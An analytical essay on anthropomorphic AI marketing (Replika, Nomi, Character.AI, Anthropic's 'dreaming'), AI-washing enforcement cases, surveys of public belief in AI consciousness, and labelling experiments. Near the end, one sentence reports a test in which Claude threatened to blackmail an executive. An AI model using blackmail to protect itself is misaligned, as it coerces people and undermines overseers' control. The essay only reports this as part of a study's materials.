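A developer who ignores Anthropic's "dreaming" feature because of its odd name might miss a real improvement. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Harvey, which makes AI products for lawyers, saw its agents' completion rates rise about sixfold in tests with dreaming. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, and a rise from 15% to 90% would be far more useful to a law firm than one from 2% to 12%. Anthropic also sells the feature and chose to publish this customer's result.

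*I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes* argues that names like "dreaming" lead people to trust the tools too much and to see qualities in them that aren't there. To support this, it quotes a paper in *AI & Ethics* that treats anthropomorphism as a fallacy that distorts moral judgements. The article gives a reason to worry about the name, but no evidence of how developers who read it understood it.

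### Companion apps

Luka, Inc. launched the companion app Replika in 2017, and Replika now claims more than 42 million users. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, quotes the app's slogan as "The AI companion who cares", which uses "who" where "that" would be normal for software. Replika's chief executive wrote, "Everyone else is building AI that thinks. We're building AI that cares" (Klochko, 2026, *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*). In the App Store, Replika says that the product "understands you", remembers the people in your life and checks in "when it matters".

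The company's help pages describe Replika in much drier terms, as a combination of language models, some of them from other companies, and scripted dialogue. On another help page, the company states that Replika "doesn't have thoughts, feelings, or self-awareness". "Cares" therefore seems to mean that the app produces kind messages, stores details about the user and sometimes starts a conversation. A lonely person may value all of that, but would be wrong to infer that anyone is worried about them.

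Replika's chatbots also display moods. According to eSafety, a chatbot's mood depends on what the user says, how often they talk to it, and how many gifts or coins they give it. Users buy the gifts and coins in the app, so they can improve a chatbot's mood by spending money.

These products produce first-person statements about themselves that can contradict the help pages. One App Store reviewer wrote that their Replika had mentioned boredom and loneliness, and the reviewer asked the company to let it talk to another AI. Replika warns that the chatbot may claim to be sentient, and says this is because its developers trained it to give responses that feel realistic. The Japan Times (2022) reported that, according to Eugenia Kuyda, then the chief executive, the company received a handful of messages almost every day from users who thought their companion was sentient. That is few for an app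 with millions of users, but most people who believed it would have had no reason to write to the company.

The rival app Nomi has used the slogan "AI companion with a memory and a soul", according to Digital Trends. In its App Store listing, Nomi describes its companions as so full of personality that "they feel alive", and claims to be the only AI with "human-level long term memory". The memory claim sounds more scientific than the one about a soul, but Nomi doesn't say how it measured this. "Human-level" is also a strange standard, because human memory is less reliable than a text file for storing facts such as birthdays, but probably better for knowing which birthdays are painful for a friend to discuss.

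Character.AI mostly sells fiction. Its Google Play listing, *Character AI*, advertises millions of user-made characters, including "legendary heroes and mischievous villains". Users can give a character a personality, a backstory and a voice without writing code. A line such as "I missed you" doesn't deceive users who know it is part of a story, just as a play doesn't deceive its audience. Fortune (2023) reported that the site displayed the reminder "Everything Characters say is made up!" More recently, the company has told users that the chatbot is "not a real person", in a notice quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Yet the company has also marketed the product as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety.

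"Feels alive" is a clever phrase because it describes the user's impression, which nobody can prove false. The table pairs some more concrete claims with what the software must do to fulfill them. The companies don't publish all the details, so the right-hand column gives the most likely mechanism.

| Product | Wording | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Nomi | Photos of what companions are "wearing and doing in real time" | An image generator makes a picture to suit the character and the conversation |
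| Nomi | A voice that varies "as their emotions change" | A speech generator varies its tone to suit the text |
| Replika | It "checks in when it matters" | The app sends a message without waiting for the user to write |
| Character.AI | Characters that "remember past conversations" | The software gives the model earlier messages, or notes made from them |

Replika comes close to what LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting", since it advertises an AI that cares but uses its help page to tell users who ask that the AI has no feelings. That page is public, though, and telling confused users the truth is better than not telling them. The more serious problem is that someone may pay for the app because of the slogan and never open the help page.

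### Why companies choose human-like names and designs

One reason companies use words like "memory" is that they make products easier to use. Almost everyone knows what to do with a chatbot that accepts "remember this", but few people would look for a setting called "persistent context storage". OpenAI emphasises the convenience of describing a camera once and later asking what fits "my photography setup" without listing the equipment again. Anthropic similarly writes that memory turns Claude into "a knowledgeable collaborator".

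Anthropic has a further reason for describing Claude in human terms. It uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" in a published document, which it calls a constitution, on how it wants Claude to behave. In a passage that Wired's article quotes, the company explains that it chose such words because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, having learned from human text. It adds that some human-like qualities may be "actively desirable". This is a claim about how to train a model well, and it could be correct whether or not the model has any experiences. It would not justify using the same words in advertisements, because customers aren't training the model.

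Ease of use justifies some names better than others. An ordinary user can tell roughly what a feature called "memory" is for. "Dreaming" is the name of a developer tool that merges duplicate notes. Developers would not guess that function from the name, and they could understand a more exact one. The name "soul" also does not seem to make an app easier to operate.

Commercial incentives explain more of the difference. Investors want to put money into a promising technology before others do, and they often can't inspect the product closely, so a founder who describes a product modestly may lose funding to one who makes bigger claims. Funds Society reported that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said new technologies "can create buzz from investors as well as false claims".

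Competition also encourages companies to describe AI in human-like words. Once one company says that its model thinks, a rival that advertises "longer intermediate outputs" will seem to have a worse product, even if the two work the same way. Companies can also use such words to set themselves apart, as Replika does when it contrasts its AI that cares with other companies' AI that thinks.

Journalists also reward vivid names with coverage. "Claude Will Soon Be Able to 'Dream'" is a better headline than one about deduplicating files, and even Wired's complaint gave the feature more publicity. Reporters can limit the damage by explaining what a feature does, as Reuters did.

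Companion apps also have an incentive to keep people talking. Replika sells gifts and a paid version, and Character.AI earns money from subscriptions and from advertisements, which now interrupt chats. In *Character AI*, the company responded to users' complaints by explaining that running millions of daily chats is expensive. A character that seems pleased to see its user is good for this business. This doesn't prove that companies chose any particular name cynically, because a word that makes a product easier to understand often makes it easier to sell.

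### Does the word "agent" sell?

Companies could be wrong about what attracts customers. *Your customers don't just want an agent. They want agents* (Macdonald, 2026) reports an experiment by Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy that advises companies on their products. The consultancy showed each of 1,014 American software buyers one marketing page, for a small-business calendar service, social media toolkit or accounting software. The page described the product without the word "agent", as one agent, or as a team of agents, while the features and design stayed the same. The buyers then said whether they would buy the product, how much they would pay, and how helpful, easy to use and trustworthy they expected it to be.

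Calling the product an agent didn't make people more willing to buy it. Interest fell slightly, but this could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.084, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if the label made no difference). The label didn't noticeably change ratings of helpfulness, ease of use or trustworthiness either.

Describing the same product as a team of agents rather than one agent raised interest by 6.3 percentage points (*p* = 0.022). That finding gave the article its title, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The study has three pairs of wordings to compare, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.017, and the result doesn't meet that threshold. The team wording also didn't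 do significantly better than the page that never mentioned agents, so sellers might attract just as many customers without the word "agent".

If the effect is real, the word "agent" may contribute little to it. Macdonald suggests an "unpacking effect", in which something seems to offer more when a description lists its parts. The team version gave each function its own agent. A page that listed separate "tools" might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

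The survey measured what people said they would do, and it covered only small-business software. Irrational Labs sells advice on product wording, but that gives it no obvious reason to find that a fashionable word doesn't work. The result is decent evidence against assuming that the word "agent" brings in more money from buyers. It doesn't show how investors respond, and a company might use the label to appeal to them even if customers don't care.

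### AI washing and the cases against it

Some companies have made claims about AI that regulators considered false. Gensler began calling this "AI washing" in December 2023, after "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how good a company is for the environment. The law firm O'Melveny's summary, *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*, describes the SEC's March 2024 cases as the first enforcement actions of this kind.

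The SEC (2024) announced settlements with Delphia, based in Toronto, and Global Predictions, saying both firms had told clients they were using AI in ways that they were not. Delphia had claimed that it used its clients' data to make its "artificial intelligence smarter" at predicting which companies and trends would do well. FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions out of $400,000 for "AI washing"* reports that Delphia made false statements about this from 2019 to 2023 in official filings, in a press release and on its website. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and both accepted a formal censure without admitting or denying the findings, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

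In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced a complaint against DoNotPay, an online service that billed itself as the "world's first robot lawyer". The product did generate legal documents, but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check it. The final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also banned the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

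Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases on any shopping site after a single tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. They alleged that workers in a call centre in the Philippines had made the purchases by hand, and that the real rate of automation was "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. The Department of Justice also said that Nate later used bots for some transactions alongside the workers, and that Saniger had raised more than $40 million based partly on his claims about AI. The indictment doesn't prove these allegations.

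Nate's customers could have received exactly what they ordered, but its investors were allegedly deceived. Whether a program or a call centre handled the purchases mattered a great deal to investors, because only a program can handle a million more at little extra cost.

The FTC brought other cases in 2025. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said that independent testing on general text had found 53%, little better than chance. The company agreed to stop making accuracy claims that it couldn't support. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could hold phone conversations in place of human sales and customer service staff. The FTC alleged that the software often failed to work as advertised, that Air AI had misled small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds, and that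 some had lost as much as $250,000. Much of the complaint was not specific to AI and could have applied to a company selling franchises or coaching courses. The agency asked a federal court to stop the conduct.

Regulators choose cases they think they can prove, so we can't tell from these cases how common AI washing is. The penalties also vary too much to say whether it is profitable. A fine of $225,000 might ruin a small adviser but matter little to a company that had raised $40 million.

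### What this law doesn't reach

In these cases, investigators could use records or tests to check whether a firm's model used client data, whether a person or a program placed an order, and how often a detector was right. The same law would apply to human-like names in some situations. If a company charged extra for a "thinking" setting that ran exactly the same way as the cheaper one, or sold a "memory" that stored nothing, it would be making a false statement about its product.

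A case is much harder to bring when the feature works as documented. OpenAI can show that its models spend longer producing an answer, and Anthropic can show what a "dream" reads and writes. A customer who concluded that the software had an inner life would have to argue that the name implied it. American law covers implied claims if they are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. It also allows "puffery", which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to take as fact. A company accused over "a memory and a soul" would probably call the phrase puffery.

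Replika's advertising contains both kinds of claim. Klochko writes that the company is building AI that cares, and that research has found Replika's users become "more social, more confident". A regulator could demand the studies behind the second claim and check whether they support it. To challenge the first, it would have to find out what customers think "cares" means, perhaps with a survey, and show that enough of them believed the software had feelings. The help page might not protect the company then, because the FTC doesn't generally accept that a correction elsewhere fixes a misleading headline. Some lawmakers have acted more directly by requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

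The phrase "robot lawyer" was also suggestive, but the FTC was able to act against it. Lawyers do a known kind of work, so the agency could ask whether anyone had compared the product's work with theirs. It would be harder for the agency to find a test for a product advertised as a "friend".

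## What surveys show people believe about AI minds

In surveys since 2021, mostly in the United States, the share of respondents who credited an AI system with some kind of experience has ranged from 11% to 67%. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers put the question, whom they asked and which answers they counted, rather than from changes in public opinion.

### What people think "AI" is

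In February 2026, the polling organisation Pew asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Robots or science fiction (including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*) were mentioned by 8%, images and videos by 7%, and generative AI or language models by 6%. Another 4% named the internet or technology in general, 3% named search engines, and 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a technology. No other answer reached 3%, so nearly four in ten people gave a rarer answer or none.

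Any survey that asks about "AI" without naming a product can record different beliefs as the same answer. Two respondents may both say that AI could have feelings when one is thinking of ChatGPT and the other of the robot from *The Terminator*.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Most surveys about AI minds date from 2021 to 2025, when fewer respondents had ever talked to a chatbot.

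### The claim that two thirds of people see consciousness in ChatGPT

The most widely reported figure comes from a mid-2023 survey by Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and Steve Fleming of University College London. A stratified sample of 300 people in the United States read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Sixty-seven percent chose a number above 1, which Colombatto and Fleming counted as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT.

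Publicity made the finding sound stronger than it was. A press release from the University of Waterloo said that two thirds of people think such tools have "some degree of consciousness", and quoted Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* said that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". But the 67% includes anyone who marked 4 out of 100 as well as anyone who marked 95, and a person who marked 4 hardly thinks ChatGPT is like a human.

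*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a follow-up that used the same scale with 410 US adults in July and August 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1, but the median rating was 6 and the mean 21.5. Since half the respondents chose 6 or less, the other half can have averaged at most about 42, which is still on the "does not" side of the midpoint. So although a majority didn't rule consciousness out, far fewer can have been confident that it was there.

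A rating of 20 is also ambiguous. It could mean a 20% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, certainty that it is faintly conscious, or a polite "I don't know". Live Science described the ratings as confidence that ChatGPT is conscious, while the university described them as how conscious people think it is. The wording of the scale allows both readings.

The share who chose the lowest rating rose from 33% to 43% between the two surveys. About half the participants in the second survey did another task before giving their ratings. That probably doesn't explain the change, because they gave slightly higher ratings than the others. Two modest samples can't establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that belief in ChatGPT's consciousness was spreading that year.

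Respondents in 2024 also rated ChatGPT much higher on thinking than on feeling. They scored it on 20 further capacities, again out of 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and pleasure, averaged 12.

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether the same people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice if they thought it was conscious. Participants guessed which of two countries had the larger (or smaller) population, saw an answer they believed was ChatGPT's, and decided whether to switch. People who had rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. People who had rated it as more conscious did not, and if anything they switched slightly less (*r* = −0.10, a very weak correlation), although they said they trusted its advice more in general (*r* = 0.25). These results give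 little support to the common worry that people will obey a machine because they think it has feelings, but the test covered only population figures, and people might respond differently to advice about something personal, such as a divorce.

### The AIMS surveys

The Sentience Institute repeatedly runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, with samples that match the US population on age, sex, race, region, education and income. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2021 and 2023 waves. Respondents were given definitions of the main terms and asked whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. In 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. These answers had not changed significantly since 2021, even though ChatGPT had come out between the two waves. Respondents did rate the mental capacities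 of AI higher than before, so apparently people can come to think that AI has more of a mind without concluding that it feels anything.

The third wave, in November and December 2024, had 1,099 respondents. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that 17% answered yes, 45% no and 38% not sure, nearly the same as the year before.

These percentages are much lower than 67%, even though the question covers every existing AI system and robot, while Colombatto and Fleming asked only about ChatGPT. The difference most likely comes from the answer choices. Someone who would rate ChatGPT at 6 or 20 on a scale of 100 has to pick "no" or "not sure" here. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a person who thinks sentience is barely possible from one who finds the idea ridiculous, if both choose "no". The large "not sure" group is probably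 the most informative result, and headlines tend to leave it out.

Pauketat and colleagues also gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only 11% of them said that sentient AI exists, and 64% said that it doesn't. The Prolific group was also more liberal, more educated and more used to AI than the main sample. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. For broader attitudes, such as moral concern for AI, Pauketat and colleagues found that differences like these did not account for most of the gap between the samples, so researchers can't remove it simply by correcting for them. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming recruited on Prolific too, so their sample may be more sceptical than the country as a whole.

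Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it, and Colombatto took this as a sign that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something has a mind. But the more experienced of the two AIMS samples was less inclined to believe in sentient AI. Neither result shows how using a chatbot changes a person's beliefs, because the first is a correlation and the two AIMS samples differ in many ways besides experience.

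### Other questions, other answers

The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in more than 70 countries about AI, reports that 36.3% of respondents have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The figure combines two experiences, and a person can have either one without believing that the AI is conscious. Readers sometimes feel that a novel understands them, and an AI can seem conscious to someone who is sure that it isn't.

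The project also found large differences between cultures. It asked people whether they agreed with a statement that begins "I will always perceive AI as a well-oiled machine" and then denies that AI is conscious. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93% to 100% agreed, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. The project gives no sample sizes for these regions, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to generalize from American results to people everywhere.

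*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports the newest survey, conducted in 2025 with 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the claims that AI is or will become capable of thought and of consciousness. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-swapping site. Most were European, and 30% of the public group worked elsewhere in the technology industry. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate what share of any population holds these views, and it is mainly useful for comparing the two groups.

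The public and the practitioners differed most clearly on creativity. Among the public, 74% strongly denied that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Those who denied it may be right if creativity requires intentions or experience, but they are underrating the technology if creativity means producing new and valuable ideas, since a system that proves a theorem mathematicians had sought for decades has done that.

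### Metaphors for AI

People may not be able to say how human they find a machine, so Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked for metaphors instead in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 Americans on Prolific, about 1,000 in each of 12 months, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They removed unusable answers, including 276 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They grouped most of these into 20 types, first with clustering software and then by hand.

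The most common types were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). A friend accounted for 2%, a god for 1% and a thief for 0.5%. One person compared AI to "a genius friend" who can be asked almost anything but doesn't have much emotional capacity.

Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like the metaphors were with AnthroScore, the pronoun test that Ibrahim and Cheng applied to research abstracts. "AI is a teacher", for example, counts as human-like. They scored warmth and competence by comparing each metaphor with lists of words that psychologists associate with each quality. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. These are presumably relative changes, so a 34% rise would take the share from, say, 30 in 100 to about 40. People compared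 AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines.

The direction of this trend is fairly convincing, because the researchers asked the same question every month and got many answers. It is less clear whether the trend reflects a change in belief, since a person who calls AI an assistant may only be describing the job it does, and "assistant" is also what the industry calls these products. Over nearly the same months, the share of people who gave ChatGPT the lowest consciousness rating rose, and the AIMS answers on sentience barely changed. Americans seem to have started talking about AI in warmer and more human terms without becoming more likely to think it has experiences.

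### Knowing less and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more inclined to use it. Four initial surveys showed that most people expect those who understand AI best to be the keenest to use it. The paper then used data from different countries and six further studies to compare people's objective knowledge of AI (literacy) with their inclination to use it (receptivity).

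Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. When a program does something that seems to require a human quality, such as writing a moving poem, people who don't know how it works are more likely to feel awe. As this explanation predicts, the pattern changed for tasks that people don't think of as distinctively human. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not account for the link.

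These studies measured whether people find a product magical, not whether they think it is conscious, but they do show why a seller might prefer not to explain a feature. Tully and colleagues suggest that firms may gain by targeting customers with low AI literacy, and that demystifying AI could make it less appealing. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) relays these suggestions to marketers, warns that emphasizing magic may lead customers to overestimate the product, and asks marketers where they would draw the line.

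### How experts answer

Experts and the public differ much less about AI minds when they answer the same question than reports on public opinion usually suggest by presenting the public as credulous and experts as better informed. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience for both groups as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The table gives the median answers.

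| Chance that AI with subjective experience ... | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The public thought it somewhat more likely than researchers did that such a system already existed, but also more likely that none ever would. Opinions varied widely within both groups. For 2024, the mean estimate was 12% among researchers and 16% among the public. Both means were far above the medians because a minority in each group gave high probabilities.

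The two-thirds figure counts everyone who doesn't completely rule out machine consciousness. If the median AI researcher gave it a 1% chance, at least half of researchers gave it a chance above zero. By the same rule, a headline could also call most AI researchers believers in machine consciousness.

The groups disagreed more about whether certain abilities require subjective experience. A majority of the public thought that an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Someone who holds the public's view and hears that a chatbot is good at therapy may decide that the chatbot feels, or may refuse to believe that it can do the work. The same assumption can therefore lead people to overrate a machine's inner life or underrate its competence.

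AI researchers' expertise in building these systems doesn't make them experts on consciousness, and specialists in consciousness disagree too. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarises an assessment in which neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers compared current systems with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate under any of them. It also cites Goldstein and Schwitzgebel's argument that some agents built on language models may already be conscious if global workspace theory is right. This leading theory roughly holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of a system at once. In another survey it cites, 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting gave a median 20% chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2030.

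The philosopher Susan Schneider holds in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* that chatbots like ChatGPT are not conscious but that other existing systems are "serious contenders". Eric Schwitzgebel argues in the draft of his book *AI and Consciousness* that "the experts do not know, and you do not know". If he is right, survey respondents who answer "not sure" are better calibrated than those who firmly answer yes or no.

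The public and the experts may disagree partly because they use the word "conscious" differently. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) reports a warning that non-specialists may not separate consciousness from agency or selfhood, concepts that philosophers also debate. Someone who calls ChatGPT conscious might mean that it keeps track of what he has typed. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's data suggest that this is not the usual meaning, because their respondents' ratings of consciousness were more closely related to ratings of emotion than to ratings of intelligence. But that is an average, and respondents have to supply their own definition when a survey doesn't give one.

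### Advertising or use?

None of these surveys can separate the effect of advertising from the effect of using the product. The people who see the most chatbot advertisements are often chatbot users, and they see the company's vocabulary and the model's fluent first-person prose on the same screen. The AIMS researchers asked how often people come across AI in "product descriptions", but in a single question that also covered films, comics, news and journal papers.

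Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting metaphors for AI in August 2024, the month before OpenAI began selling models that "think", so that label can't have caused the rise they found in human-like metaphors. The word "assistant" could have caused it, since it was already in wide use, but chatbots were also getting better at conversation during those months, which could have had the same effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control which words people see.

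## What experiments show about labels, wording and companion framing

Researchers randomly divide people into groups and give each group a different description of an AI system, so a large difference in the groups' answers probably comes from the description. Some researchers have changed only one label, others have reworded whole articles, and others have changed what people hear about the system. The effects range from undetectable to very large.

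### Single labels

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested ten terms on 397 people, most of them in Britain. Each person saw one term, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and rated statements about it, for example that it "has intentions". People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, especially "computer program" and "automated system". They rated it as more capable than "algorithm" or "machine learning", but about as capable as "computer". The label accounted for 14% of the variation in how human-like people found the system, so most of the variation was among people who saw the same term.

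The participants then judged whether the system would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human. The label made no significant difference to these ratings, and no term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The task mattered far more, with average ratings of about 3.7 for identifying faces and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a person may have led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

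In a second experiment, 622 people read one of two short stories from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system tells a factory worker which machine part to check. In the other, it evaluates a call centre worker from recordings of his calls. The researchers gave the system one of six labels or replaced it with a human manager.

In the call-centre story, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". Average trust by label ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale. Langer and colleagues describe the lower trust in "artificial intelligence" as an overall result, but because of how they set up their analysis, it applies only to the call centre. In the factory story, the averages ranged from 4.60 to 5.28, so even the least trusted label there was trusted more than any label in the call-centre story. "Sophisticated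 statistical model" was the most trusted label for evaluating calls and the least trusted for assigning factory work, so a company can't pick one label that will win the most trust everywhere.

The choice of label can also affect what researchers conclude. Lee had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign factory work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four labels, including "algorithm", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. Comparing the labels by statistical significance makes them look more different than they were, because two results of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

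Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, also measured what people did with a system's advice. In their first study, 115 people said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from systems with various labels. In the second, 568 people received advice under one of the labels. The tasks were predicting share prices and judging romantic attraction. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

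weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses that a share will cost $100, sees advice of $140 and settles on $120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more, both on share prices and on romantic attraction. People who think of chatbots as programs for conversation could reasonably doubt a chatbot's share price estimates. This explains less of the result for romantic attraction, where a program that talks to people might seem to have an advantage.

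Cicek, Gursoy and Lu reported in 2024 that people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned artificial intelligence, apparently because they trusted it less. The effect was stronger for products they considered risky. The word "agent" did not sway the software buyers in Macdonald's experiment. In these experiments, the term "artificial intelligence" made systems seem more human-like, but where it affected trust, it usually lowered it, whereas critics often worry that a human-sounding label will make people trust a machine too much.

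### Changing the wording but not the facts

Critics of anthropomorphic language object to whole sentences as well as to labels. Inie and colleagues (2024) found that human-like descriptions made no overall difference to how much people trusted AI products. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how anthropomorphic sentences affected a wider range of opinions among Americans with no background in computer science.

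The researchers took three published articles about LLMs and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. They wrote two versions of each article, keeping the facts the same. The human-like version used verbs such as "think" and presented the AI as the one acting. The plain version used verbs such as "process", or presented the AI as a tool that people use. For example, one article said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the researchers changed the quoted phrase to "the mechanisms behind them" for the plain version.

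Each participant answered a set of questions, read one version of a seven- or eight-page text, and answered the questions again. The researchers dropped anyone who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong, which left 815 people, including 97 who read a different text about the dangers of AI. Three of the 13 outcomes measured were about whether the user, the developer or the AI is to blame for harm, and seven were about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other people. The other three were about humans losing control of AI, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

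The calculation is simple for the question about society, which had a five-point scale. Among people who read about LLMs, the average rating rose by 0.13 points with either version. Among those who read about recommendation systems, it rose by 0.10 with the human-like version and 0.05 with the plain one. The estimated effect of human-like wording is therefore

(0.13 + 0.10)/2 − (0.13 + 0.05)/2 = 0.025,

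or one fortieth of a point.

An ordinary significance test can't tell us whether such a result means that wording has no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

*BF*<sub>01</sub> = *p*(data | no effect) / *p*(data | an effect).

For the question about society, the Bayes factor was 8.21, so the data were about eight times as probable if wording has no effect as if it has one. The probability that wording has no effect also depends on what you believed beforehand. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 89% confident that there is no effect, while someone who thought an effect four times as likely as no effect should be about 67% confident. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence,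 above 10 is strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, they found moderate evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will become as good as human teachers (Bayes factor 1.78). The outcomes overlap, since one is an average of six others.

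A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers assume. Hou and colleagues treated an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale, as a small but meaningful effect. A result close to zero is strong evidence against effects of that size but much weaker evidence against tiny ones. When they halved that size and repeated the analysis, the number of outcomes that favoured no effect fell from seven to two for LLMs and from ten to three for recommendation systems. They call the results generally consistent, and no outcome switched to favouring an effect. Still, the results are much better evidence against a large effect of wording than against a small one.

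The text about the dangers of AI, included as a check, showed that the experiment could detect changes in these opinions within a single session. It covered catastrophic risks, the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Its readers' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, 16 times the estimated effect of wording, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37.

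The check worked clearly for only those two outcomes. For three others the evidence favoured no change, and for eight it was inconclusive, so we can't be sure that any text would have changed people's minds about, say, who is to blame for harm. The warning probably also affected the fear of losing control. The questions about this fear were milder before the reading (for instance, whether AI can influence opinions) than after it (whether humans might be unable to turn AI off), so agreement fell in every group. It fell by only 0.14 points after the warning, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 after the ordinary articles. The researchers compared the fall after the warning only with zero, so their analysis doesn't show this difference.

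To test whether readers pick up human-like wording, the researchers also had participants describe a screenshot of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Readers of the articles about LLMs didn't seem to pick it up. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 18, the strongest evidence of no effect in the main analysis. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the warning led its readers to describe chatbots in more human terms, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

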